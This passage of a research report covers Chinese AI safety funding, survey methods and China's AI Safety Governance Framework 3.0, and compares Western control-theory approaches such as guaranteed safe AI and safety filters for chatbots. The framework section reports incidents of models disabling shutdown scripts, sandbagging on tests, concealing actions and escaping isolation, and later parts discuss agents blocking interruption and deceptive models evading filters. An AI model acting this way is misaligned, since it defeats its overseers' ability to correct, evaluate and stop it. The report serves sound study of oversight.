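- the leader needs a doctorate or a senior post, must have been born in 1966 or later, and must give the project at least six months a year
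- a ministry, a provincial science department or another approved body has to recommend the application
- experts who helped to write the tasks may not apply

The office reviews progress at set points before deciding on further support. A company that adds its own money must show three years of audited accounts and should contribute cash, which cannot come from other government projects. Foreign scientists may lead a project if a mainland institution employs them. NYU Shanghai, which New York University founded with a Chinese partner, advertised the call to its researchers in *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), so foreign ties do not by themselves rule out a bid.

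Outside these programmes, companies support research in two main ways. One is to fund a joint centre, such as Tsinghua's with Toyota, where the company usually pays under a multi-year contract and both sides have a say in the projects. The other is to have their own staff do part of the research. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the company TetraBOT took part in AEGIS, the safety filter for robot arms, and Huawei researchers worked on InferenceGuard. Staff contributions appear in a paper's list of affiliations but may not be mentioned in its acknowledgements.

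### What the calls of 2026 mean by safe and explainable

NSFC published eight calls on 30 September 2026, listed by the news site 科学网 (ScienceNet) in *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). Two have AI in their titles. One belongs to a joint fund with Shenzhen, and the other supports young researchers who apply AI to energy science. A third call, from four NSFC departments, covers basic research for the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for commercial use of drones and other low-flying aircraft. None of these three titles contains the word anquan. The low-altitude call is probably the closest to the work in the earlier sections, because drones that share an airspace have to keep their distance at every moment.

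The national AI programme's June call, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), has four research directions and six tasks, each to be finished in two years. The programme office wants China to reach the world's leading level in AI and to use AI more widely in the economy, society and national defence. Its aims also include, near the end of the list, a fairly complete set of AI laws and ethical norms.

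Safety comes up in the first task, which covers "scientific agents", AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The office wants a common platform to schedule and coordinate these agents and run them safely, with standard interfaces and operating constraints. These constraints could resemble the ban on deleting a folder, which a filter on an agent's commands can enforce, but they would not ensure that an agent reports its results honestly.

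NSFC wants more theory from its major research plan on explainable AI. The plan's 2026 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, lists three weaknesses of deep learning: it is not robust, people cannot explain its results, and it needs too much data. NSFC wants mathematical results on how well networks approximate functions, how they perform on new data and when their training converges. It also wants methods that combine learning with rules. This would suit a group that proves things about neural-network controllers. However, the plan's aims and core questions do not mention anquan. NSFC's reasons for the plan include China's leading position in international technological competition. "Explainable" here describes a method that scientists understand and can rely on. An alignment researcher might use the same mathematics to identify a model's goals, but NSFC does not include that among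 the plan's aims.

Provincial governments write about safety in more commercial terms. In *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026), Jiangsu province asks for industry-specific language models that are safe, trustworthy, compliant and controllable. The targets include the size of the training data, accuracy at least 20 per cent above that of a general model, and a response time of no more than 50 milliseconds, all of which are easier to measure than trustworthiness.

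The word for "controllable" (kekong, 可控) is as ambiguous as anquan. A few lines earlier in the same guide, Jiangsu uses it for an innovation system that China controls itself, without depending on foreign suppliers. A search of Chinese grant documents for "controllable AI" would therefore find industrial policy as well as research on how models behave.

Hunan's guide, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南* (2026), lists the "endogenous anquan" of large models in the same line as network architectures, reasoning and multi-agent systems. The phrase comes from Chinese cybersecurity, where it means protection built into a system from the start. Proposals on either alignment or keeping hackers out might fit under this heading.

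### Money for alignment research

In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino wrote that independent AI safety researchers in China have "basically no money". *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered the funding of Chinese safety research on 15 October. On 20 October, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) compared Corvino's argument with the available figures and found that none of them measures how much independent groups receive.

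The closest figure comes from Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data, which estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. That category does not separate AI safety from other science, so it cannot confirm or refute Corvino's description.

Under China's law on overseas non-profit organisations, a foreign foundation may fund activities in China only if it registers an office there or works through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these rules and the scarcity of Chinese philanthropy for the field favour researchers inside established institutions.

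This fits Concordia AI's July 2026 finding that 20 of the 28 key groups it identified in frontier AI safety research were at universities. A university group has salaries, students and access to NSFC funding. Corvino's complaint therefore applies to people outside the universities and is little evidence of what a group such as Yang's can spend.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) is a November appeal for donations and investment from outside the universities, posted on the English-language forum LessWrong. CMLKevin and Sun write on behalf of a Chinese AI safety community that offers courses. They want to inspect the training tasks that data companies sell to Chinese AI developers, because faulty tasks can teach a model to collect reward without doing what was intended. They estimate that the main developers each have only five to ten people working on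 alignment and harm reduction. They have an interest in describing a shortage because they are raising money, but they also say that their students often work for these developers, so the estimate may rest on some direct knowledge.

Yang has had one source of support with foreign links, the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a centre in China. It made Yang a China Fellow for 2024–2025. The institute's profile of Yang does not include the value of the fellowship. The institute describes Yang's research there as "human-AI safe interaction and value alignment", so it saw Yang as an alignment researcher. The fellowship cannot explain the group's move from robots to language models, because the paper on Safe RLHF had already appeared in 2023.

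Western funders have set up programmes solely for this kind of research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million. The partners included a Canadian government institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million programme on safe learning-enabled systems.

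The Western programmes differ mainly in labelling their money as alignment funding, rather than in the size of a single grant. £1 million is about 9 million yuan, close to what NSFC's larger projects with companies receive, although the British figure is a ceiling and the Chinese one an average of direct costs. Because of the label, anyone can see how much a funder has set aside for alignment, and a control engineer who reads the call knows that an application would be welcome. In China, a grant for the same research may be listed under "machine learning" or "intelligent vehicles" among tens of thousands of others, so the Western totals are not enough to establish whether China spends less, or how much less.

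### Whether vehicle money sets the agenda

Toyota and Horizon Robotics support a group in a school of vehicle engineering that tests its algorithms on cruise control and lane keeping, but the two papers in the table give little sign that the sponsors chose the subject. Yu and colleagues had support from both companies, yet their tests used a cart, a small drone and the simulated robots of Safety-Gym, with no road traffic. (One of those robots is called a car, but it drives around an open floor.) Zhao and colleagues had no company funding, and their running example, taken from earlier research, is a car that follows a line. Control theorists like to use cars as examples regardless of who funds them, because the equations are short and collisions are easy to understand.

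Li's group may also have attracted Toyota's money because it already worked on driving, as a carmaker would want in a research partner. The group would very likely define safety the same way without Toyota, since control engineers used that definition long before the joint centre existed.

Sponsors can still influence a group slowly. A company that pays for students and supplies problems helps decide what those students learn to do, and some of them later lead research. Two of the three NSFC grants in the Tsinghua paper came from joint funds, where the partner may have helped choose the topics, as the petroleum company did in the February call. Nobody can tell from the grant numbers whether this happened. Finding out would take the project titles, the contract with Toyota, or a count of the group's research topics before and after the money arrived.

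The group has at least once done work that no carmaker needed, when it tried feasible policy iteration on puzzles from alignment research. It added explicit constraints to the puzzles, but control engineers are trained to start with such constraints, so their training is enough to explain the choice without a sponsor's influence.

At Peking University, outside demand may instead have drawn the group toward alignment. Yang has led alignment work on language models including the commercial Baichuan2 and ones from Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, and HKGAI, a Hong Kong centre. Developers need their language models to refuse dangerous requests. The Berggruen profile gives no dates or sums for these projects, so the group's interest in alignment may have led to them rather than the reverse.

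State funding could matter more than either kind of company. The Tsinghua group's general grant came from NSFC's engineering department, where the reviewers are likely to know vehicles and machines. If the same researchers proposed a project on deceptive language models, the proposal would normally go to the information sciences department. There they would compete with computer scientists who have worked on such models for years, and their record in vehicle control would count for less.

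## How policy documents and surveys define Chinese AI safety

Grant records seldom show which Chinese projects concern AI safety, so people abroad learn about the field largely from surveys. The best-known are from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Its 2024 list of leading research groups includes only one that also works on constrained or verified controllers. China's national framework for AI safety is broader and includes faulty control algorithms among its risks.

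### How Concordia AI counts

Concordia AI published *The State of AI Safety in China* in May 2024, seven months after a first edition. The report collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese researchers. Each paper had to study a frontier model, usually a large general-purpose model and sometimes a model for scientific research. Concordia used this rule to keep the set of papers clearly defined and acknowledged that it excluded many safety papers on smaller models.

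Concordia identified the leading groups from the last two or three names on each paper, which it calls "anchor" authors because they probably guided the research. It listed a group if one of its members was an anchor author on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 in the first edition, which had much looser criteria. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little on the subject since 2023, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

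Output averaged 6 papers a month over seven months, then nearly 15 a month over the last six months of the period, for a total of about 130. Alignment was the most common subject. Concordia also sorted papers into robustness, systemic safety (such as watermarks and protection against cyberattacks) and several kinds of monitoring.

Concordia AI released its 2026 edition and a companion website on 14 July. According to EconoTimes, the count rose from around 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, and the number of key groups grew to 28. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit to Chinese researchers, describes a more than tenfold rise in Concordia's database, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60. The rise is eight- to tenfold if measured from the 2024 edition's average of 6 a month for mid-2023.

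EconoTimes describes the 2026 count as one of frontier AI safety research, so its scope seems similar to that of the 2024 count. EconoTimes names only one organisation, Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The 2024 edition is more useful for checking who is included, since its text names ten of the 11 key groups.

| Group | Main systems studied | Among the ten named groups | Other named groups at the same institution |
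|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, School of Vehicle and Mobility | Cars, drones, simulated robots | No | Two, both on language models |
| Tsinghua, Department of Automation | Robot arms that follow instructions | No | The same two |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Software | Systems with random disturbances | No | None |
| Southwest University | Small neural-network controllers | No | None |
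| East China Normal University | Small neural-network controllers | No | None |
| ADP groups in Beijing and Shenyang | Industrial and other nonlinear systems | No | None |
| Peking University, Yaodong Yang's group | Language models and robots | Yes | One, on computer vision and digital art |

The Tsinghua automation group could not have made the list with AEGIS, its safety filter for robot arms, because that paper appeared in 2025. Among the other groups, Concordia lists Yang's, which trains language models, but none that work only on controllers. Both Tsinghua groups on the list study language models, so the list does not cover the university's safety research in general.

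### Institutes and associations

After Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes, researchers abroad looked for Chinese bodies that did similar work. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes several. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which probably has considerable influence over Chinese companies because it leads an industry alliance. Another is Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support the AI industry. The lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and built a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench.

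None of the groups in the table belongs to either institution. This kind of search is more likely to find bodies that evaluate general-purpose models, as government safety institutes do, and could miss a verification group with strong proofs. It is therefore a weak test of whether control theorists contribute to AI safety.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest thing to an official counterpart. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) attributes it to years of work by people with strong connections to the government and abroad. The paper highlights Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner,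 and Xue Lan, a State Council adviser.

None of the three is a control engineer. Yao founded the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. Jianyu Chen, who co-wrote the Tsinghua paper on reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, has a second affiliation there. This connects one control paper to the association through an employer, but it is not evidence that the method played any part in the association's work. Similarly, a university's membership would not show which of its laboratories take part.

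The association may also be losing importance. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. The latest national framework names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for such work.

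### Three kinds of safety in the national framework

China released version 3.0 of its national AI safety framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, at the opening of its annual cybersecurity week. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it also writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It published the first version of the framework in 2024 and the second in 2025. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided the work on version 3.0, and research institutes and companies took part.

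The framework is guidance rather than law. Writing about version 2.0, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that such a document could still preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar point about version 3.0 in a television interview, comparing the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, transcript reprinted by the news site 华侨网, 2026).

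TC260 sorts risks by their source: flaws in the technology, the ways people use it, and its wider effects on society. The term anquan covers all of them, including the risk that foreign export controls cut off China's supply of chips. Sorting the risks by what goes wrong is more useful for a comparison with control theory. Suppose a language model runs a household robot. If the robot repeats a banned political slogan, that is a failure of content security. If its arm knocks over a kettle, the system is unreliable. If it disables its own off switch to finish a chore, people have begun to lose control of it.

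The framework addresses content security throughout its sections on models and data. TC260 warns that attackers can use malicious instructions to make a model produce unlawful information, and that bad training data can have the same effect. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research which found that political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI. In its 2024 edition, Concordia found that AI safety projects at several influential Chinese industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security, not frontier risks.

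Control theory can help enforce a ban on unlawful sentences only if someone labels them, as crowdworkers did for Safe RLHF. Those labels include a category for controversial topics and politics, so even Safe RLHF, the strongest link between safe learning and alignment research, involves some content security.

The framework comes closest to control engineering in its treatment of reliability. TC260 gives embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots or vehicles, its own section. In one entry, it warns that mistaken decisions by the underlying model, perception errors, defects in control algorithms and hardware faults can disrupt production, injure people or damage the machine. Other entries cover false sensor readings and vehicles or drones whose combined behaviour goes out of control. According to Wen, the section exists because AI systems' actions now have physical effects.

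Several methods from Chinese universities address these entries. UniQQ, the verification tool, allows for noisy sensors, but it requires the distribution of the errors, and an attacker who feeds a sensor false signals can cause errors that don't follow that distribution. TC260 also mentions sudden changes of light, and different lighting made SafeVLA's robot less safe.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from those elsewhere. The argument is most convincing for content security, where the state decides what counts as harm. It is much less convincing for reliability, since Chinese and American engineers would agree on whether a robot had hit a person.

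### Loss of control as a matter of written rules

One of TC260's five principles is to prevent loss of control, so that AI always remains under human control. TC260 warns of models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. According to the preface, AI has begun to improve itself, and its development might outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. Alignment researchers study these same problems.

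A box in the framework describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

- Models that received an order to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Models that wanted a higher test score used security holes or configuration errors to escape their isolation and broke into real outside systems.

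Control-theoretic methods would help with some of these much more than others. "Never change the shutdown script" is a written constraint that a command filter could enforce, like the ban on deleting a folder. The escapes are harder to prevent. Isolation is also a written constraint, but it failed because the environment had gaps its designers did not know about. In control terms, their model of the system was wrong, and a proof based on it would have been wrong too.

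Deliberate underperformance has no obvious equivalent of the constraint h(s) ≤ 0. A model that cannot solve a problem may give the same answer as one that deliberately fails, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart from the output alone. The evaluator would need a way to identify the model's goal, which control theory does not provide.

Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent such problems are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. In its own monitoring of models for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

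In its framework, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight and calls innovation the first priority, whereas the Tsinghua vehicle group ranks safety above reward. Wen describes TC260's approach as a "dynamic balance" in which measures tighten as risk rises and loosen as it falls, which is closer to the adjustable penalty of a Lagrange multiplier than to the fixed limits of a feasible set.

### What "controllable" means

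Xinhua's notice says that the framework follows the principle of ensuring that AI is "safe and controllable" (anquan kekong). The word kekong ("controllable") has several meanings, even within the framework. TC260 recommends regulatory trials of new products in which the risks are kekong, meaning that officials can keep the consequences small. It also writes that models that resist shutdown challenge their "operational controllability", by which it means people's ability to direct a system. It names the ability to interrupt a system separately. Jiangsu province's funding guide uses kekong in another sense, for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

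Control theorists use "controllable" in a fourth sense, which goes back to work by Rudolf Kalman around 1960. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. Chinese textbooks call this nengkong (能控) or kekong. It is a property of the machine and its motors, and it does not guarantee safety. The cart at position 3 with speed 2 is controllable in Kalman's sense because its motor can eventually bring it to rest anywhere on a long enough track, but it cannot stop without first passing the limit at 5.

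Yang's group uses "controllability" as alignment researchers do. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues first posted in October 2023, sets out four principles for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. In the survey, controllability means that a system's actions and decisions remain subject to human oversight and intervention. This is close to the official concern about shutdown and quite different from Kalman's definition.

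In the Tsinghua version of the interruption puzzle, the agent should press the button that stops people from interrupting it. The resulting policy is safe in the control-theoretic sense because it meets every constraint its designers wrote. But an agent that learned to do this to its operators would be a clear case of lost controllability by the standards of TC260 and the Peking University survey.

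"Verification" also means different things in control theory and alignment. Ji, Qiu and colleagues divide alignment into "forward" work, which trains systems, and "backward" work, which checks and governs them. Backward work includes verifying human values, which means testing whether a system follows moral and social norms. Groups that work on barrier certificates take the inequality they check as given, while Ji, Qiu and colleagues treat the values as the main difficulty.

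The survey has no main section on safe RL or on formal proofs about controllers. It covers reinforcement learning mainly as a way to train models on human feedback, and control methods would fit most naturally under its robustness principle. The lack of a main section on safe RL is striking because Ji and Yang also worked on OmniSafe, so they knew that literature well.

### Who writes the standards

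The framework's categories matter most if they become standards, and control engineers have little visible role in setting those standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a working group on AI safety standards. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates information technology security. At the first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for international cooperation, including mutual recognition of test results.

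TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate human companions. Of these, guardrails are most like a safety filter. A language model's guardrail is usually a second program that screens prompts and answers, and it works without a model of the dynamics or a proof.

Research on agents may create more demand for control methods. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a wave of Chinese studies in which agents put completing a task ahead of safety, or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate ones. A CMDP or a feasible set is meant to prevent the first failure, provided someone can write down the constraint. Neither method helps with the second if the disguise also fools whoever measures the cost.

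### Why the surveys leave control theory out

Some groups may be missing from Concordia's list because they don't work on the problems that frontier models pose, or because the selection rules exclude relevant work. These explanations are hard to separate, because the main rule requires a paper to study a frontier model. The best test is the work of Yang's group, which shows that the rule selects papers by the kind of model they study, whatever their mathematics. OmniSafe and Safe RLHF share most of their authors and much of their mathematics, and both appeared in 2023, within the period that the 2024 edition covers. Safe RLHF meets the rule because it trains a language model, but OmniSafe trains simulated robots and so does not qualify.

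The rule also affects research outside control theory, such as interpretability. Concordia found relatively little Chinese work on interpreting frontier models, and attributed this partly to the use of smaller models in much interpretability research. Feasible policy iteration would also be excluded because it uses small models, although its tests include puzzles from alignment research. TC260's list of risks sets no minimum model size and includes control algorithms.

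There is still a good case for the first explanation. Concordia classifies systems by their generality and potential for harm, and excludes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as narrow and low in risk. A braking controller is at least as narrow. Unlike AlphaGo, it can kill someone, but its failures stay local, and Concordia is concerned with systems whose failures might spread across society. The Peking University survey also supports this explanation. Ji, Qiu and colleagues were not bound by any rule about frontier models and had first-hand knowledge of safe RL, yet they organised alignment around feedback, oversight and human values.

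Concordia's other rules probably matter less, since they apply only after a paper has passed the test of studying a frontier model. Counting only the last two or three authors could miss a professor who is listed first, as Ding Wang was on the 2025 review of ADP. The threshold of three papers favours groups already committed to the subject over control engineers who try it once. Concordia also judges the groups' standing partly by best-paper awards at nine machine-learning conferences, where ADP researchers seldom publish, but this does not affect which groups are listed.

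Both explanations therefore hold for most of the work on vehicles and certificates, which does not address frontier models and is excluded by the rule for that reason. They may not both hold for robots that follow language, because VLA models are built on large models of images and text. SafeVLA, AEGIS and the LIBERO-Safety benchmark might qualify, depending on whether Concordia treats a robot model as frontier AI. The 2024 edition already included a paper from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research which argued that agents should fit human intentions, the dynamics of their environment and their own limits on money and time. A control engineer would recognise the last two as a model of the system and a set of constraints.

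Concordia's totals are a reasonable guide to Chinese research on frontier models, but they don't measure how much Chinese researchers do to make other AI systems safe. The same rule would exclude most of the work by Mitchell, Tomlin and Ames on reachability and barrier functions, which the Chinese groups build on, if it were applied to the United States, so the missing names don't reveal a divide unique to China.

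## Western programmes that join control theory to alignment

Concordia AI's survey leaves out most control theory, but some prominent alignment researchers in the West want to build on it. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple realised they had been working on similar proposals. With 13 others, they set out a common approach called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a British public research programme that began with the same aim. Two control researchers at American universities, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, instead proposed treating a conversation with a chatbot as a safety game.

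### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) begin their case for guarantees with the limits of testing. They point out that specialists examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They accept that tests can support a numerical claim. For example, a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this is generous, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. The result may also no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

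Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to provide a guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which predicts what the system's outputs will cause
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For the cart, the world model is its equations of motion, the specification is x ≤ 5, and the verifier checks a barrier certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this division, which they do not present as new, to household robots, medical advice and the screening of DNA orders, where the model and the specification are much harder to write down.

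They need a world model because a verifier without one can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a chatbot never prints a certain phrase. It cannot check whether a piece of advice hurts someone, because that depends on what the person does next.

They also use "safety" more broadly than control engineers do. Lamport's definition covers only bad things that must never happen, whereas their specification may include any important requirement, such as telling the truth. A system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, as it can with "stay below 5". This rules out open-ended goals such as "reduce harm without limit", which would always give the system a reason to do more.

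Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, and they consider only the top three levels strong enough. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is what Xue's certificates provide. Test runs like those of the Tsinghua vehicle group fall in the lower half. Level 4 on the specification scale, which runs from 0 to 7, is a logical rule that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. Dai and colleagues first gave Safe RLHF a strict constraint of roughly this form, requiring that a learned cost never exceed zero, and then relaxed it.

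Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, show what a verifier can do when the model and the specification are available. Clark Barrett of Stanford University worked on both this paper and the one on guaranteed safe AI. The team proved properties of a neural network that steers a spacecraft, using a second network as the certificate. The certificate's value must meet three conditions:

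- it is at most β at every starting state
- it is at least α, a number larger than β, at every unsafe state
- from any state where it is at most β, it falls by at least ε per step until the spacecraft reaches its goal

If β is 1, ε is 0.01, and the value never drops below zero, the spacecraft arrives within about 100 steps. It cannot enter an unsafe state on the way because the value would have to rise. To make the certificate easier to train and check, Mandal and colleagues fix its value in advance at goal states and unsafe states. For larger problems, they link several certificates, each covering part of the state space. They still describe such certificates as hard to learn and even harder to verify for complex systems, as the Chinese verification groups have also found.

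### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally designed its Safeguarded AI programme around a "gatekeeper", a framework that would let powerful AI systems act only with a verified guarantee. ARIA hoped to show that such systems could be profitable in safety-critical industries, and thereby build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees.

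The programme has since changed course. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Paying a team to train specialised models seemed much less valuable because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications for this funding closed, Dalrymple thought that probably no team would be selected, and ARIA cancelled the competition.

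The current plan, set out by Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, gives a second reason, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for training models to developing mathematical tools. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme will end in late 2027.

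The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and help people check the assumptions behind them. The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. An American defence programme had already shown that verified software could resist attacks. ARIA also expects AI companies to use the tools in training. A proof is much harder to fake than a test result because it has to cover every case, while a model can pass tests by exploiting gaps in them.

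The plan still includes control theory. Ammann lists barrier functions, CBFs and reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of evidence the tools should support. The supermartingales are certificates for reach-avoid problems with random disturbances. AI would find a certificate, which is the hard part, and a small, trusted program would check it. Researchers at Southwest University divided the work the same way in 2020.

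The link to alignment has weakened, however. The original plan was to constrain powerful AI systems themselves, while the new one is mainly to verify what they produce, such as software or a power-grid controller. A proof that a firewall is correct remains valid even if the model that wrote it is misaligned, but it doesn't restrict what that model does elsewhere.

The programme also funds research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and people affected by the system may disagree about what the limit should be. The Chinese verification groups rarely face this question, because the designers of a line-following car choose how far it may stray from the line.

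### A conversation as a safety game

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) apply control theory to chatbots. They argue that developers cannot judge a chatbot's messages in isolation, because harm often depends on how a person responds over several turns. They put people's preferences in the reward and their critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, in the constraints. Fisac had also led the 2019 work on learning reachability from experience, which Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua later set out to improve.

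The state z is the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation, including what it has inferred about the user and the world. The chatbot chooses a message a, the user responds with an action u, and the representation changes to z′. A function h(z) is positive if the system judges that someone's critical need may have been violated. With the signs used for the cart, which are the reverse of those in the paper, the safety value function satisfies

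V(z) = min over a of max over u of max{ h(z), average of V(z′) }

This is the HJ reachability equation with an opponent. In the aircraft example of Mitchell and colleagues, the opponent was another pilot. Here it is the user, and the calculation is done for the worst response among those the designers consider plausible. If V(z) is zero or below, the chatbot should have a way to keep the user safe whichever of these responses the user gives.

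Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who is home alone and asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Suppose h is 1 if a metal bowl is in a running microwave and −1 otherwise. The chatbot is about to tell the child to take a bowl. Whether this message is safe depends on what the child might do:

- If the child always waits for the next message and obeys it, the chatbot can still warn about metal later. The value after the message is −1, so the message is safe.
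- If the child may start the microwave without waiting, the value is 1. The chatbot should ask for a microwave-safe bowl instead.
- If the child may also ignore warnings, no message is safe, and the conversation is already outside the feasible set.

Designers may exclude reckless behaviour, such as doing something harmful despite knowing the consequences. That would rule out the third case only if the child understood the danger.

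A chatbot that optimised only V would be too cautious to be useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter. For each message the ordinary chatbot proposes, a monitor checks whether a separate fallback policy, trained only for safety, could still prevent harm afterwards. If it could, the filter lets the message through. If not, the filter replaces the message. They prove that the system never enters a state it classifies as a failure, whatever the ordinary chatbot proposes, provided that the conversation starts in a safe state, the user behaves as assumed, and the monitor predicts correctly.

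The proof covers only failures that the system detects. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that the system can miss some, and give the example of a chatbot that insults a member of a minority without detecting the effect.

The equation has another gap because it averages over whatever the chatbot observes next, apart from the user's response. If one observation in ten would reveal a fire, with a value of 1, and the other nine would reveal nothing wrong, with a value of −1, the average is −0.8, so the equation would class the situation as safe. The average constraint in Safe RLHF similarly allows safe responses to offset harmful ones.

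The paper's evidence is a few exchanges in which GPT-4 had to recognise hazards, with no experiment on a working filter. GPT-4 called a metal bowl in a microwave dangerous, and pointed out that a chatbot giving popcorn instructions had not mentioned suitable bowls. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. It suggests that a language model could help to supply h, but it does not test whether anyone can compute V, which requires looking ahead through many possible conversations.

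InferenceGuard, the method that gives each response a safety budget, addresses a simpler version of the problem. Its small prediction network serves roughly the same purpose as V, and it needs no opponent because the user cannot interrupt a response. In tests with InferenceGuard, 9 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses were still unsafe. Keeping a whole conversation safe should be harder because it also depends on the user's behaviour.

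### From a car to a conversation

To apply control theory to a chatbot instead of a car, researchers have to replace measured quantities and known equations with learned ones. The table compares a typical car-control problem with the game Bajcsy and Fisac propose.

| What the method needs | Car | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed, from sensors | The model's internal representation of the conversation |
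| Constraint | A minimum distance | A learned judgement that someone may have come to harm |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | A learned prediction of how the representation will change |
| Limits on the opponent | The strongest wind or hardest braking to allow for | A learned set of plausible human responses |

Each learned component adds errors, and those errors may share a cause. A car's distance sensor can be wrong while its equations of motion are right, but in the chatbot the same network may supply all four entries. If that network has never learned that a metal rim on a china bowl can cause sparks, it may omit the rim from its representation, fail to predict the sparks and classify the situation as harmless.

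Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a safety-engineering calculation that shows why independence between safeguards matters. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, both fail once in 10,000 cases when their failures are independent, but once in 100 when they always fail in the same cases. A filter that relies on the chatbot's own representation is closer to the second situation than a filter with separate sensors is.

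A deceptive model would cause a different problem, because the filter would judge safety from the internal state of the system it is meant to constrain, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer a model's goals from that state. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that a filter nobody can remove would help detect misaligned behaviour, but this would work only if the representation revealed the danger even when the model was trying to cause it.

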